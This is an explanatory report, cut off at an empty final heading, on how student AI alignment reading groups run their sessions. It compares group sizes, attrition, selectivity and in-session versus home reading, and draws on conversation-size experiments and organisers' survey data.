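# Discussion formats in introductory AI alignment reading groups

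## What happens in an introductory alignment reading group?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. It includes outer alignment, which is writing a training objective that matches what developers want, and inner alignment, which is ensuring that a system trained on a sound objective doesn't learn some other goal. Student groups usually teach both as part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers deliberate misuse and the laws that might prevent it. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a student group's eight-week syllabus, devotes one week to each. The other six weeks cover forecasts, threat models, methods of oversight, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), governance and careers.

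An intro programme is a course of about six to eight weekly sessions for newcomers to AI alignment. Many student groups call it a fellowship. Participants meet in a cohort, a small group that usually keeps the same facilitator throughout. The facilitator keeps time and guides the discussion by asking questions, but does not lecture. Each week has a few core readings that everyone is expected to read and a longer list of optional ones.

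People join to understand and evaluate the arguments, and to find out whether they want to work on the problem. Groups weight these aims differently. AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, wants participants to gain a vocabulary for talking about AI risk and to form their own views instead of deferring to other people's. AI Safety UCI, at the University of California, Irvine, presents its programme as a first step in exploring a research career. Brown AI Safety Team's *Spring 2026 BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2026) lists both a critical perspective and a later career among its goals.

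The aims can favour different formats. An organiser who cares most about understanding will set aside time for the text and have facilitators correct mistakes. Judging the arguments requires disagreement, and so longer discussions and probably some readings by critics. A person testing a career needs to meet researchers and try a small piece of the work, and a weekly discussion offers little of either. Organisers and participants also judge success differently. One participant in a 2021 programme had toyed with the idea of safety work for five years and came out fairly sure that it was the wrong career. That was useful to learn, but it would count as a loss in any survey of career interest.

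### A two-hour session

The third week of *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), an unsigned reading list for a fellowship, is a fair example of an ordinary evening. The core readings cover the current trajectory of AI and how it could end badly, and their listed times total about 100 minutes. The rest of the timetable below follows *Running Program Sessions*, a facilitator guide for groups in effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources. The guide's sample plan has five minutes for arrivals, five for a break and ten for wrapping up.

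In the first five minutes, people arrive, take some food and sit down. The organiser has already decided how many people will be in the group, whether the same people will return next week, and whether to pay for dinner. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, its term-time sections have about ten participants and two facilitators, and its online summer sections have about six participants and one facilitator.

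From 0:05 to 0:25, everyone reads a page of data on AI trends in silence for ten minutes, then the group discusses it for ten. This is in-session reading, as opposed to pre-reading, which participants finish at home. The organiser also chooses between paper and screens, and sets the rules of conversation. In *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, the agenda for a first meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2025, the facilitators ask people to give their names before speaking and to close their laptops during discussion, except for notes and quick searches.

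From 0:25 to 0:45, the group spends ten minutes reading the second text, a forecast of what a language model might be able to do in 2030, and ten minutes discussing it. A written question, statement or scenario starts the discussion. An open question is the quickest prompt to use. BlueDot Impact, which now runs the best-known online courses in the field, describes a slower method in its *Template Session Plan* (2024). Participants mark how far they agree with claims such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs", compare votes in pairs and then talk as a group. That exercise takes over half an hour, so a group with ten-minute slots would have to drop a reading to use it.

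0:45–0:50. Break.

From 0:50 to 1:10, participants read two short essays for ten minutes each, one on AI systems that speed up AI research and one on why gradual progress can still be fast. The organiser has chosen several short texts over one long one. Some people finish early while others are still on the second page, so the facilitator must either cut the reading short or shorten the discussion.

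From 1:10 to 1:50, participants spend 30 minutes reading the longest piece, on how the world could stumble into an AI catastrophe, and 10 minutes discussing it. The full plan schedules 70 minutes of reading and 30 minutes of discussion. Brown AI Safety Team aims for about an hour of each. BlueDot's participants read beforehand, so they can spend nearly all of a 110-minute session on activities.

From 1:50 to 2:00, the facilitator closes the session and collects feedback. *Running Program Sessions* suggests that each person offer a takeaway, a remaining confusion, a comment on the session, or some combination. In BlueDot Impact's plan, participants write for five minutes, then talk for five. Writing takes longer to set up, but it gives the organiser a record and includes people who would not criticise a session aloud.

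Opening sessions differ from later ones. At Carnegie Mellon, the first twenty minutes of *AI, AGI, AI Safety* went to introductions, the programme's structure, expectations and a survey. The session had 135 minutes of material for a two-hour slot, with 85 minutes of timed items followed by a 50-minute "if time permits" block. Planning extra material is arguably sensible, provided the facilitator knows in advance what to drop.

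### Where the format comes from

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was an open discussion group that read a paper or blog post at each meeting. Newcomers lacked the background and gradually stopped coming, and people who knew the field learned little from the conversation. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to write a structured curriculum, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks). Ten leaders of local groups tested it in early 2021, in two cohorts of five.

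That summer EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, ran the programme online with 168 participants and 28 facilitators. The organisers ranked applicants by prior knowledge and grouped people with similar backgrounds into cohorts of about five. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for roughly two hours at home and then met for a 90-minute discussion. They could then spend four weeks on a project of their own. About 120 participants (71 per cent) attended at least three quarters of the discussions. Respondents to the final survey rated the discussions 7.8 out of 10 and the readings 7.5, but the written exercises only 5.7, partly because facilitators rarely brought the exercises into the discussions.

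BlueDot Impact later took over the course, which became AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*. It kept the format of home reading, video calls and a project, and each call lasted two hours.

Campus groups developed a different format. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the organisers describe how a group of about 15 students who read papers together once a week grew over three months in 2022 into two large organisations with an intro programme. Their version of Ngo's curriculum, *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, has eight two-hour meetings, with all the reading done in the room. The format differed online: in *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, in-person participants got two hours, a meal and no homework, while online participants met for one hour after about an hour of reading at home.

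A new group can borrow nearly all its materials. In *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, Landes invites student societies to adapt BlueDot's reading lists, exercises and discussion documents without asking permission, as long as they credit the source and use their own name. The Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025) drew on BlueDot's reading list.

The table compares that group with BlueDot Impact's own online course, *Technical AI Safety*, and with four student programmes from 2026: those at MIT and Irvine, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* at Harvard, and the *AI Safety Fellowship* at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne.

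| Programme | Session | Preparation | Food | Entry requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Alignment, autumn 2026 | 2 hours, 8 weeks | None | Dinner | No background needed; MIT students have preference |
| AISST, Harvard, spring 2026 | 2 hours, 8 weeks | Not stated for 2026; none in 2024 | Dinner or lunch | Basic machine learning; about half of past applicants got in |
| AI Safety UCI, spring 2026 | 1.5–2 hours, 8 weeks | None | Dinner | None stated |
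| *AI Safety Fellowship*, EPFL, spring 2026 | 90 minutes, 40 of them reading; 4 weeks | None | Dinner | Basic machine learning |
| Carnegie AI Safety Initiative, spring 2025 | 2 hours, 8 weeks | None | From the second meeting | None stated |
| BlueDot Impact, online | 2 hours, 6 weeks or 6 days | 2–3 hours of reading and writing per session | None (video call) | Basics of how language models learn |

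Some of the dates are uncertain. The EPFL announcement gives no year, but its Thursday sessions start on 19 March, which fits the 2026 calendar. BlueDot's description is also undated, but Landes listed the course among those running in February 2026. AISST was taking applications for spring 2026, but the accompanying text counts past programmes only up to autumn 2023, so the acceptance rate may be out of date. The "none" for Harvard's preparation comes from AISST's summer 2024 announcement.

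The student programmes are strikingly similar, but they copy one another, so this is weak evidence that they have found the best format. CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* at Columbia shares whole sentences with the Harvard announcement, and Irvine's line about a first step in exploring a career appears word for word in an earlier programme from Brown AI Safety Team. These programmes also don't represent all university groups. In 2024, when there were about 70 such groups worldwide, some experienced organisers thought that a large portion, perhaps most, still assigned the reading as homework.

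### How anyone knows what works

Most of the evidence consists of organisers' impressions. These deserve some weight, since organisers watch the sessions and notice who stops coming. But organisers are comparing one term with the next, and several things change between terms. The Harvard organisers preferred in-session reading to the home reading they had used in spring 2022, but they also thought that smooth logistics, good facilitators, selective admission and printed texts had helped.

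A poll at OASIS 3.0, a 2024 workshop for people who run AI safety groups, quantified such impressions. It was the last step of an exercise that drew on 13 university groups. In June, 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online. They decided to ask each university for a separate account of its experience because they feared that groups writing a joint guide would absorb each other's opinions. Of the 11 universities they approached, seven sent an account. The organisers of the exercise distilled these accounts into 21 claims about running a group, and in August around 15 people at the workshop voted for or against each claim. They also voted on which claims to discuss, and then talked through eight, mainly the controversial ones.

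The result records what some committed organisers believed after reading and talking about each other's work. Participants and people who had dropped out of a programme had no vote. Most claims drew between 7 and 12.5 votes, including half votes, which is fewer than "around 15" suggests. A lopsided result therefore reflects agreement among perhaps ten people, whose groups had partly learned from the same sources. The organisers who wrote it up called the opinions rough early guesses, which seems right.

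Experiments in schools, universities and workplaces can show whether a way of reading or discussing caused a difference in results, provided the researcher assigns people to methods at random. But the participants often study for a grade, read easier texts or have no choice about attending, whereas a student in an intro programme can stop coming. These experiments are most useful where the same mechanism plausibly applies to intro programmes, e.g. in how much people remember of a text after a delay.

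Organisers often rely too heavily on participant surveys, which usually ask about interest in a safety career at the start and again at the end. Suppose ten students begin, six rating their interest at 7 out of 10 and four at 2, so the average is 5. If the four leave and the six give the same answer in the final week, the average rises to 7, although nobody has changed their mind. Something like this may well have happened at Harvard in 2022, where average interest rose from 4.7 to 7.4. Around 40 per cent of participants stopped attending before the end, and only about 45 per cent answered the first survey and 65 per cent the second. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, the organisers' own account, attributes part of the rise to selection.

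The 2021 programme avoided one part of this problem by asking both questions at the end, so the same people answered each. Their reported likelihood of a safety career rose from 57.5 to 68 per cent. But this method relies on people accurately remembering what they thought months earlier, and only 83 of the 168 participants filled in the form. Those who had stopped attending were presumably the least likely to do so.

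Even if every participant answered a survey and remembered accurately, the results could not isolate the effect of a discussion format. They would also reflect the texts, the facilitator, new friends, free dinners and whatever else happened that term. In autumn 2022, for example, the release of ChatGPT could have raised students' interest in AI without any reading group. To learn whether in-session reading helps, an organiser would have to run it alongside pre-reading in the same term, randomly assign participants to one or the other, and count the dropouts in each.

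Organisers can easily ask participants about their interest in a career, but the answers are weak evidence of whether they understood the arguments. The 2021 organisers did not test understanding, but they listed such a test as an improvement to make. Participants who finished that programme were keener on average than when they began, but they often named inner and outer alignment among the ideas that still confused them.

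## How large should a group be, and should its membership stay fixed?

People often discover that they have misunderstood an idea when they try to explain it aloud, and in a larger group each person gets fewer chances to try. If n people share a 60-minute discussion equally, each speaks for 60/n minutes. The group has n(n−1)/2 pairs of people who could respond to each other.

| Group size | Equal share of 60 minutes | Pairs | Quietest person's time, if each person speaks three quarters as much as the next most talkative |
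|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 minutes | 6 | About 9 minutes |
| 7 | About 8.5 minutes | 21 | About 3 minutes |
| 12 | 5 minutes | 66 | About 40 seconds |

Increasing a group from 4 people to 12 cuts each person's equal share of the speaking time to a third. It also raises the number of pairs from 6 to 66, so two particular people may well never answer each other in a one-hour meeting. If the facilitator speaks for 10 of the 60 minutes, each member of a group of 12 has just over four minutes to speak.

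The last column is closer to a real discussion. The ratio of three quarters is only an illustration, but speaking time does tend to follow this pattern. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, cite research going back to the 1950s in which each additional member contributed exponentially less. In groups of ten or more, the top four or five speakers did most of the talking.

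People in a group tend to talk in pairs. When one person speaks and a second replies, the first person is the most likely to speak next. A quiet member therefore has to break into their exchange, and in a large group several others may be waiting to do the same.

### Experiments on conversation size

In their own experiment, Fay and colleagues randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Each student read a page about a journalism student who had plagiarised his final-year thesis, then ranked 13 issues by their importance to the case. The groups sat round a table and discussed the case for about 20 minutes as if they were a university committee, with no facilitator. Afterwards each student ranked the issues again, this time by what the group had said and agreed.

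The researchers compared these second rankings, adjusting for how much people had agreed beforehand. In groups of five, members' accounts of the meeting were closest to those of the people with whom they had exchanged the most turns, and the most talkative member had no special influence. In groups of ten, members' accounts were closer to the most talkative person's, and whom they had talked with made no detectable difference. People in the larger groups also took longer turns (22 words on average against 17) and interrupted less.

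In a second experiment, 100 people listened to recordings of the discussions. They agreed with the dominant speaker about what had mattered, but only when they heard a group of ten. Fay and colleagues concluded that speakers address the whole room in a large group but talk mainly to the person they are answering in a small one.

The worry for an introductory programme is that newcomers will defer to whoever talks most, often the facilitator or a student who has already read a lot about AI risk. In a group of ten, the others may leave with that person's idea of what the argument was. But the experiment measured what people thought their group had discussed, not what they learned. The students also met only once, with nobody to restrain the talkative ones. The experiment doesn't show whether a group of seven behaves more like a group of five or a group of ten.

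When people are free to choose, they usually form conversations of four or fewer. Dunbar, Duncan and Nettle (1995), in *Size and Structure of Freely Forming Conversational Groups*, observed 1,057 conversations in a college refectory, outside university buildings during fire drills, and at a museum reception. They counted everyone who was speaking or clearly paying attention to the speaker. About 54 per cent of the conversations had two people, and 94 per cent had four or fewer. Only three had seven. In the refectory, the largest conversations occurred in social groups of six to nine people, which is about the size of many reading groups. The researchers took this as a sign that people first try to keep everyone in one conversation and then give up.

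It is unclear why the limit is around four. Dunbar and colleagues thought the main cause was the difficulty of hearing over noise and distance. *Something to talk about*, by Krems, Dunbar and Neuberg, proposes instead that people struggle to keep track of what more than three others are thinking. The researchers classified 175 campus conversations by topic. Conversations averaged 2.3 members when people discussed what an absent person thought or wanted, 3.1 when they mentioned an absent person without discussing that person's thoughts, and 3.4 when they mentioned nobody absent. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not assign the topics, so people may just prefer to gossip in smaller groups.

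The limit on conversation size applies to casual talk. Krems and colleagues explicitly exclude lectures, juries and business meetings, where rules or a chair settle who speaks. A facilitator does the same job, so eight people can follow one discussion. The research is more useful for deciding what to do when the facilitator steps back, because four people can probably manage their own conversation but eight probably can't.

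A large group can give each member more time to speak by splitting up. Ten minutes in pairs gives each of 12 people five minutes to speak, as much as an hour of equal turns in the full group. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, who founded the group at the University of British Columbia, also says that the best discussions at their events usually happened among two to five people.

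The facilitator should probably choose the subgroups. In separate research on casual social groups, Dunbar found that as groups grew beyond four, they tended to split into more single-sex conversations. Putting the subgroups in separate rooms may also help. In one of the 1995 refectory samples, observers recorded 51 men and 53 women speaking in mixed conversations when the whole social group was having one conversation. When the group had split into two or more conversations, they recorded 36 men and 17 women. Dunbar and colleagues suggest that women's voices are harder to hear over background noise. The numbers are small and the explanation is speculative, but moving half the group next door takes little effort.

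### Starting size and attrition

Organisers have mostly chosen groups of four to ten people. In summer 2022, Ninell and Karan divided a little over 20 people in Berkeley, California, into groups of four to six, each with a facilitator. UBC aimed for about six to eight, and split the 32 people it accepted to its first intro programme into four groups. The Harvard and MIT organisers began autumn 2022 with about 130 participants in 13 groups, an average of ten per group. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, about 60 were still attending near the end of term. If the departures were evenly spread, a typical group had shrunk from ten people to four or five.

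Small groups also need more facilitators. An organiser with 32 participants needs four facilitators for groups of eight, but eight facilitators for groups of four. Facilitators can be hard to find, and only one person from UBC's first term wanted to facilitate in the second. An organiser who insists on groups of four may end up assigning half of them to facilitators who can't answer basic questions about the reading. MIT's present arrangement of ten participants and two facilitators takes as many facilitators as two groups of five would, but it lets a new facilitator learn beside an experienced one, and the group can split whenever the discussion needs it.

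If eight people start and 40 per cent leave, as at Harvard in 2022, four or five should remain (8 × 0.6 = 4.8). Each person's equal share of an hour then rises from 7.5 minutes to between 12 and 15, which is not a problem.

If each person independently has a 60 per cent chance of staying, a cohort of eight will keep 4.8 people on average, but it has about a 17 per cent chance of ending with three or fewer. That chance is 66 per cent for a cohort that starts with five and about 5 per cent for one that starts with ten. Real departures are not independent, because friends may leave together and a thinly attended session gives the others a reason to stop coming. Cohorts of eight or ten therefore probably shrink to three or fewer more often than these figures suggest.

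An organiser who expects to lose 40 per cent of participants should start with eight to ten people and use pairs or smaller groups during the crowded first weeks. An organiser whose participants nearly always stay can start with five or six. For a new group with no attendance record, eight seems a reasonable guess.

### When to merge or close a group

The Centre for Effective Altruism asks facilitators of its online programmes to contact staff if three or fewer people are actively attending (*Attendance*). That threshold is sensible because, with three regulars, a single absence leaves two people and a facilitator, and anyone who hasn't understood the reading will find it hard to stay quiet. One week of low attendance may only mean that exams are close, so it makes sense to wait for a second such week before changing anything.

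Whether to merge groups depends on how the remaining people are spread across them. Four groups of eight that lose 40 per cent have about 19 people left. If each group has kept four or five, merging gains little, and somebody will probably drop out because of the new meeting time. If the groups have 7, 6, 4 and 2 members, joining the last two makes a good group of six. Adding the two people to the group of seven would be easier to arrange if they are free that evening, but it would bring the largest group to nine. Groups that merge should also have reached the same week of the syllabus.

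Organisers can plan a merger from the start. *You can run more than one fellowship per semester* recommends running one weekly cohort and one intensive cohort during the autumn break, then combining them for the second half of the programme. Participants then expect new people to join, and nobody feels that their group has failed.

If only one or two people still come and there is no other cohort for them to join, the organiser should close the group and tell them so. They can finish the readings in one-to-one conversations with the facilitator, take a guaranteed place next term or join an online course. This is kinder than letting people turn up to an empty room. The Berkeley group had no such plan and mostly stopped meeting after a short retreat, when many of the participants returned to their universities. Two of them carried on with projects.

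### Fixed cohorts and drop-in meetings

A fixed cohort lets the facilitator build on earlier weeks. If everyone has already discussed how a training objective can go wrong, the next session can begin with inner alignment. The members also get to know one another, which plausibly makes it easier to admit confusion, and they notice when someone is missing. A drop-in meeting requires less commitment from newcomers, who can try one evening without committing to eight. But the facilitator can't assume that anyone knows what was discussed last week, and has to plan food and exercises without knowing how many people will come.

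UBC ran a weekly policy reading group that was open to anyone and averaged around five people per session. Its facilitators spent two to four hours a week choosing readings and planning. Lucy and Josh advise other groups to run a programme that requires more commitment if they can. Five is a good size for a discussion, but an average of five may mean eight people one week and two the next, and perhaps not the same people. UBC also ran a fortnightly discussion group, which drew six to nine people on average, but their views differed so much that it was hard to maintain a shared understanding. The organisers would now hold social events instead.

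This is weak evidence against drop-in attendance itself. The policy group covered a different subject from the intro programme, and the organisers chose the format because they had no one to lead a full governance course. They also didn't run a fixed policy cohort alongside it.

The Berkeley organisers reached a similar view after running fixed groups with loose rules. They admitted everyone, did not penalise absence and counted each attendee as a win. In their retrospective, Ninell and Karan conclude that casual arrangements make people slack off. They recommend calling the programme a fellowship, recording attendance and stating the rules at the start. However, their participants were summer visitors and the facilitators were also taking the course for the first time, so stricter rules might not have saved the groups.

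Open meetings seem better suited to people who have finished an intro programme. The Harvard group's regular members chose each week's paper from whatever someone wanted to read. One of the organisers said in a comment under *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that this depended on members already knowing the basics, and that other groups should run something more structured.

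A fixed cohort still needs an early chance for people to leave. CUEA, Columbia University's effective altruism group, gave participants in its *Project Based AI Safety Reading Group* two weeks to decide whether they could commit to the next six. Anyone could leave at that point without embarrassment, and those who stayed would have a better discussion. Early departures are also easier for the organiser to handle. If three people leave in week two, the organiser can rearrange the groups for the remaining six weeks, whereas by week six little of the programme is left.

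*Consider splitting your fellowships into two parts* proposes advertising only the first four weeks of an eight-week programme, then letting participants choose whether to continue, stop or do the second half later. More people may sign up for four weeks than for eight. However, the post acknowledges that some people who would have carried on out of habit may leave at the halfway point.

Attendance rules deal with members who stay on the list but rarely come. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's online programmes, the facilitator decides whether someone who has missed three sessions can stay. Staff introduced flexibility for illness, work and family, but had also received a lot of feedback that low attendance made discussions worse. Leaving the decision to the facilitator seems right for a student group too, because someone who misses three weeks with flu and catches up is less of a problem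 than someone who comes every other week and needs everything explained.

### How selective to be

At OASIS 3.0, the 2024 workshop for organisers, participants voted nine to two that intro programmes should be selective, for example by accepting fewer than half of applicants. In discussion, they put more weight on a minimum standard than on any fixed acceptance rate, and they assumed that a group had plenty of applicants. They also voted nine to three against choosing talented people over motivated ones.

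Several large programmes have been less selective than that. UBC accepted 55 per cent of its first applicants, and Harvard and MIT enrolled about 130 of just over 230 applicants in 2022. Even so, the organisers of AIS Collab Germany, another programme of weekly discussion groups, list better screening among the improvements they want to make.

McCurdy and Woodside gave several reasons for running a selective effective altruism fellowship at Yale. People who come late or not at all make it normal to do so, and someone who knows that another applicant wanted their place may feel more obliged to use it. With fewer participants, the organiser can also rely on the best facilitators and get to know everyone. McCurdy and Woodside defended selection on these grounds until they checked whether their interviews had picked the right people.

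Interviewers at Yale scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six criteria and usually admitted the top 15 or so. McCurdy and Woodside later ranked participants by how involved they became with the group, from dropping out to becoming its president. They compared this ranking with the interview scores using Spearman's rho, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For four cohorts in 2019 and 2020, the values were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, so the interview scores did not detectably predict who would stay involved.

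Readers objected that the calculation left out everyone Yale had rejected. One pointed out that height may not predict pay among professional basketball players, but teams are still right to pick tall people. Similarly, interviews might weed out applicants who would have left after a week, even if they don't help rank the good ones. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed for the two spring cohorts, so the scores should have varied enough for a relationship to appear.

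That reply helps, but the cohorts were very small. With 15 people, rho has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected. Another problem is that the ranking measured involvement in a student group, so someone who came to every session, argued well and then joined a research lab elsewhere would have ranked low.

Despite these flaws, I would give the Yale figures more weight than the poll on whether organisers can spot the most promising applicants. Organisers see how the applicants they accept turn out, but almost never learn how those they reject would have done.

 

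The poll is better evidence on whether uncommitted people spoil a session, since organisers watch that happen.

An organiser can screen for commitment without ranking people. Yale's revised plan was to accept everyone who completed the application, turned up to the interview, had the time and did not seem plainly hostile to the ideas. Its six facilitators could take 30 people. If more than 30 qualified, the organisers would give priority to students about to graduate and promise anyone left out a place in a later cohort.

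## Should participants read before the session or during it?

Even committed applicants have exams and jobs, so some will arrive without having opened the text. An organiser can either try to make people read at home or give everyone time to read in the room.

Alignment courses originally had participants read before the session. In Richard Ngo's original version, *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, participants work through the week's core readings alone, with a list of key ideas and notes on the texts, and choose one of two exercises. Each group then discusses the readings and exercises, and can draw on a set of prompts. The facilitator can open with a question about the text if people have read it.

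Harvard's student group tried something else in spring 2022. According to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, members met on Monday evenings, ate dinner and spent about half of the two hours reading a paper in silence. Nearly all of them were already considering a career in AI safety. That autumn, the Harvard and MIT groups adapted Ngo's course to the same method. Each of the eight two-hour meetings runs roughly like this:

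1. The organiser chooses short texts, most of which take no more than 20 minutes, and prints them.
2. The facilitator decides in advance how long to discuss each text and which one to drop if time runs short.
3. Everyone reads the first text in silence. People who finish early start on printed copies of the further readings.
4. When the slowest reader has finished, the group discusses the text. With a long or difficult paper, the facilitator may stop everyone halfway for questions.
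5. The facilitator ends the discussion on time and the group starts the next text. If the conversation is unusually good, the facilitator can let it run and skip a reading.

Waiting for the slowest reader to finish usually worked at Harvard. If someone reads much more slowly than the rest of the group, the organisers suggest starting the discussion before that person finishes and encouraging them to look at the texts before later meetings, which brings back some of the homework.

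*How to run a high-energy reading group*, a guide for groups on any subject, recommends reading dense documents in even shorter stretches, spending five or ten minutes on a section and then pausing to discuss whatever was interesting or confusing. It compares this to Amazon meetings, which begin with everyone silently reading a six-page memo because nobody reads it beforehand.

### How much text fits into an hour

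Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. The average adult read English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute, and most adults fell between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a participant would read 14,280 words in an hour.

A facilitator who waits for the whole group has to plan for the slowest reader instead. At Harvard, slower readers took about 1.5 times as long as faster ones. At that ratio, if the fastest person needs 40 minutes for a set of texts, the slowest needs 60, and someone halfway between them needs 50. If the person in the middle reads at the average speed of 238 words per minute, the texts can total 238 × 50 = 11,900 words. The fastest person then reads about 298 words per minute and the slowest about 198, both within Brysbaert's usual range.

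| Group | Slowest reader's speed (words per minute) | Words in 60 minutes | Longest text for a 20-minute slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average readers, ordinary prose | 198 | 11,900 | About 4,000 words |
| Slowest person at the bottom of the usual range | 175 | 10,500 | 3,500 words |
| Average readers, a technical paper that slows everyone by a quarter | 149 | About 8,900 | About 3,000 words |

The quarter in the last row is a guess, but a reasonable one. Brysbaert describes older timed tests where students read easy paragraphs at about 309 words per minute and harder ones at about 212, although the harder test also lasted longer. People reading English as a second language are slower too. A simple rule is to estimate the minutes needed by dividing the word count by 200 for an essay and by 150 for a technical paper, then check the estimate against how long the reading takes at the first meeting.

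Planning the time is easier if the texts are equally difficult. Lucy and Josh used a single textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, at UBC and thought its consistent difficulty was an advantage over reading lists that put a technical paper after a simple blog post. A couple of their students would have preferred a variety of authors.

In every row of the table, the fastest reader has 20 minutes to spare over the evening. At 298 words per minute, they could read nearly 6,000 more words in that time, so an organiser should choose the extra reading with some care.

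An hour of reading in a two-hour meeting also leaves less than an hour for discussion. If arrivals, a break and the closing round take 20 minutes, a group of eight has 40 minutes to talk, or five minutes per person. If members read beforehand, a 90-minute meeting with the same 20 minutes of overhead gives them 70 minutes, or almost nine each.

The difference is larger over a whole programme. The 2021 online course included about 14 hours of reading and 10.5 hours of discussion. The Harvard and MIT version takes 16 hours altogether, about eight of them for reading. Its participants therefore read little more than half as much and have less time to talk, but they spend a third less time overall, and everyone in the room has seen the text.

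### Results from Harvard, MIT and UBC

The Harvard organisers preferred in-session reading to the pre-reading they had used earlier because they thought participants understood and discussed the texts better and had more energy. They suspected participants had been rushing through the readings just before meetings. Participants who read in the room could also ask the facilitator about anything confusing as soon as it came up. Two-hour meetings did not seem to tire anyone, possibly because reading and talking alternated.

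But nobody tested comprehension, and the autumn groups had other advantages. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, all but one of the reading-group facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. The organisers also watched how groups that met early in the week responded to each text, and tried to replace weak texts before the other groups met. They sometimes gave different groups different texts as an experiment, and with 13 groups they could have tested home reading in the same way.

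Participants rated the programme 8.6 out of 10, but the organisers reported no rating from the spring group for comparison. The rise in career interest from 4.7 to 7.4 is hard to interpret because about 40 per cent of participants left and many others skipped the surveys.

Departures alone probably don't explain the whole rise. Suppose everyone had answered and nobody had changed their mind. The 60 per cent who stayed would have averaged 7.4 from the beginning, so the 40 per cent who left would have averaged 0.65 out of 10 (0.6 × 7.4 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 4.7). That is hard to believe of people who had applied for a course on AI safety.

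Departures and missing answers together could explain much more of the rise. If the people who left had started with an average of 3, those who stayed would have started at about 5.8. If the final survey's 65 per cent response rate also refers to people still attending, and those who didn't respond would have averaged 5.5, the true final average would be about 6.7, a rise of less than one point.

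Some participants probably did become more interested, but the reading format was only a small part of what they did that term. Many of the keenest went on retreats with guests from AI companies and research organisations, and several people at each retreat said afterwards that they were significantly more likely to work in alignment or a related field.

The difference between Harvard and MIT is more informative than the survey. Both used the same texts and in-session format, but MIT lost significantly more participants. The organisers suspected the causes were the lack of an office, a later start, fewer friends joining together and perhaps a local dislike of reading groups. In-session reading evidently doesn't guarantee attendance, and the 2021 online course kept most of its participants despite assigning homework.

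UBC's sessions also had about an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion. Lucy and Josh asked participants in their first term to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 from 22 responses after the first session and 3.69 from 16 responses after the last. The median was 3.5 both times.

Missing responses could easily explain this rise. The scores must have added up to 75 the first time and 59 the second. If the 16 people who answered the second form gave the same scores both times, the other six had a combined score of 16, an average of about 2.7. In that case, the average rose only because those six left or skipped the second form.

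The Harvard and UBC results do not show whether in-session reading works, because neither programme had a pre-reading group in the same term for comparison. Harvard's results looked better, but this may reflect other differences between the programmes. Harvard asked how far people were considering a safety career, while UBC asked whether they intended to have one, which is a stronger commitment. UBC had also attracted many members who cared mainly about present-day problems such as bias and deepfakes.

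At the 2024 workshop for organisers, attendees voted nine to two in favour of in-session reading. Nobody asked to discuss the claim, so the group didn't hear why two people disagreed. Supporters thought that many reading group participants skim texts at home, and that reading in the session helps people remember the material and gives them a shared starting point. The vote adds some weight to the Harvard organisers' impression.

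### A pilot that favoured home reading

One organiser of effective altruism groups tried in-session reading in an introductory course on effective altruism, copying the format, and came to prefer pre-reading. He ran the course for about 40 people over two rounds, lengthening the sessions from 60–90 minutes to two hours and switching between reading and discussion roughly every 20 minutes.

Participants tended to want the format they didn't have. Those who read during the session wanted readings to do at home and more discussion, while those who were assigned reading at home often hadn't managed to prepare and wanted to read during the session. An organiser who changes the format in response to such complaints may get the opposite ones next term.

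Facilitators generally preferred home reading because they worried less about covering every text, and they disliked interrupting a good conversation to return to silent reading. Attendance may have improved a little, but people still missed sessions for other reasons.

Reading during the session would also have meant cutting much of the course's text. Its first four sessions assigned around 300 pages, or 75 a week. At 300 words a page, that is 22,500 words a week, almost twice what an average group can read in an hour. The organiser also liked people to follow links between articles at home, which a timed session discourages.

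He described most of this as speculation. His only strong conclusion was that organisers of very motivated groups should consider asking members whether they would like to read at home. As a rule of thumb, he also suggested reading technical texts in the session and accessible ones beforehand.

The rule fits both cases, since the Harvard texts were more technical than his and each organiser preferred the format that the rule recommends. But the two programmes also had different facilitators, participants and aims, so the match may be a coincidence.

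There is a good practical argument for reading essays before the session and technical papers during it. A facilitator can summarise an essay about the future of AI in three minutes, and someone who hasn't read it can then join the discussion. A paper on superposition, in which a neural network represents more concepts than it has neurons, is much harder to summarise. Someone who gets stuck on the second page at home may learn nothing from the rest, whereas in the session they can ask for help.

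Technical papers are slow to read. In 20 minutes, participants can read only about 3,000 words of one, and some will need to look up a term or go back to the beginning. BlueDot Impact asks participants in its technical course to prepare for two to three hours per session, which is too long to fit into an evening meeting.

The organiser's exceptions suggest that it is better to decide based on whether participants will read the text at home and understand it without help. He would assign difficult texts as homework to people who already know the field and are keen to read them, but he would have busy policymakers read during the session, whatever the text. Newcomers to alignment often won't do the reading at home or won't understand it alone, so in-session reading is a reasonable default for their core texts, and long essays can be optional.

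### How many people do the reading?

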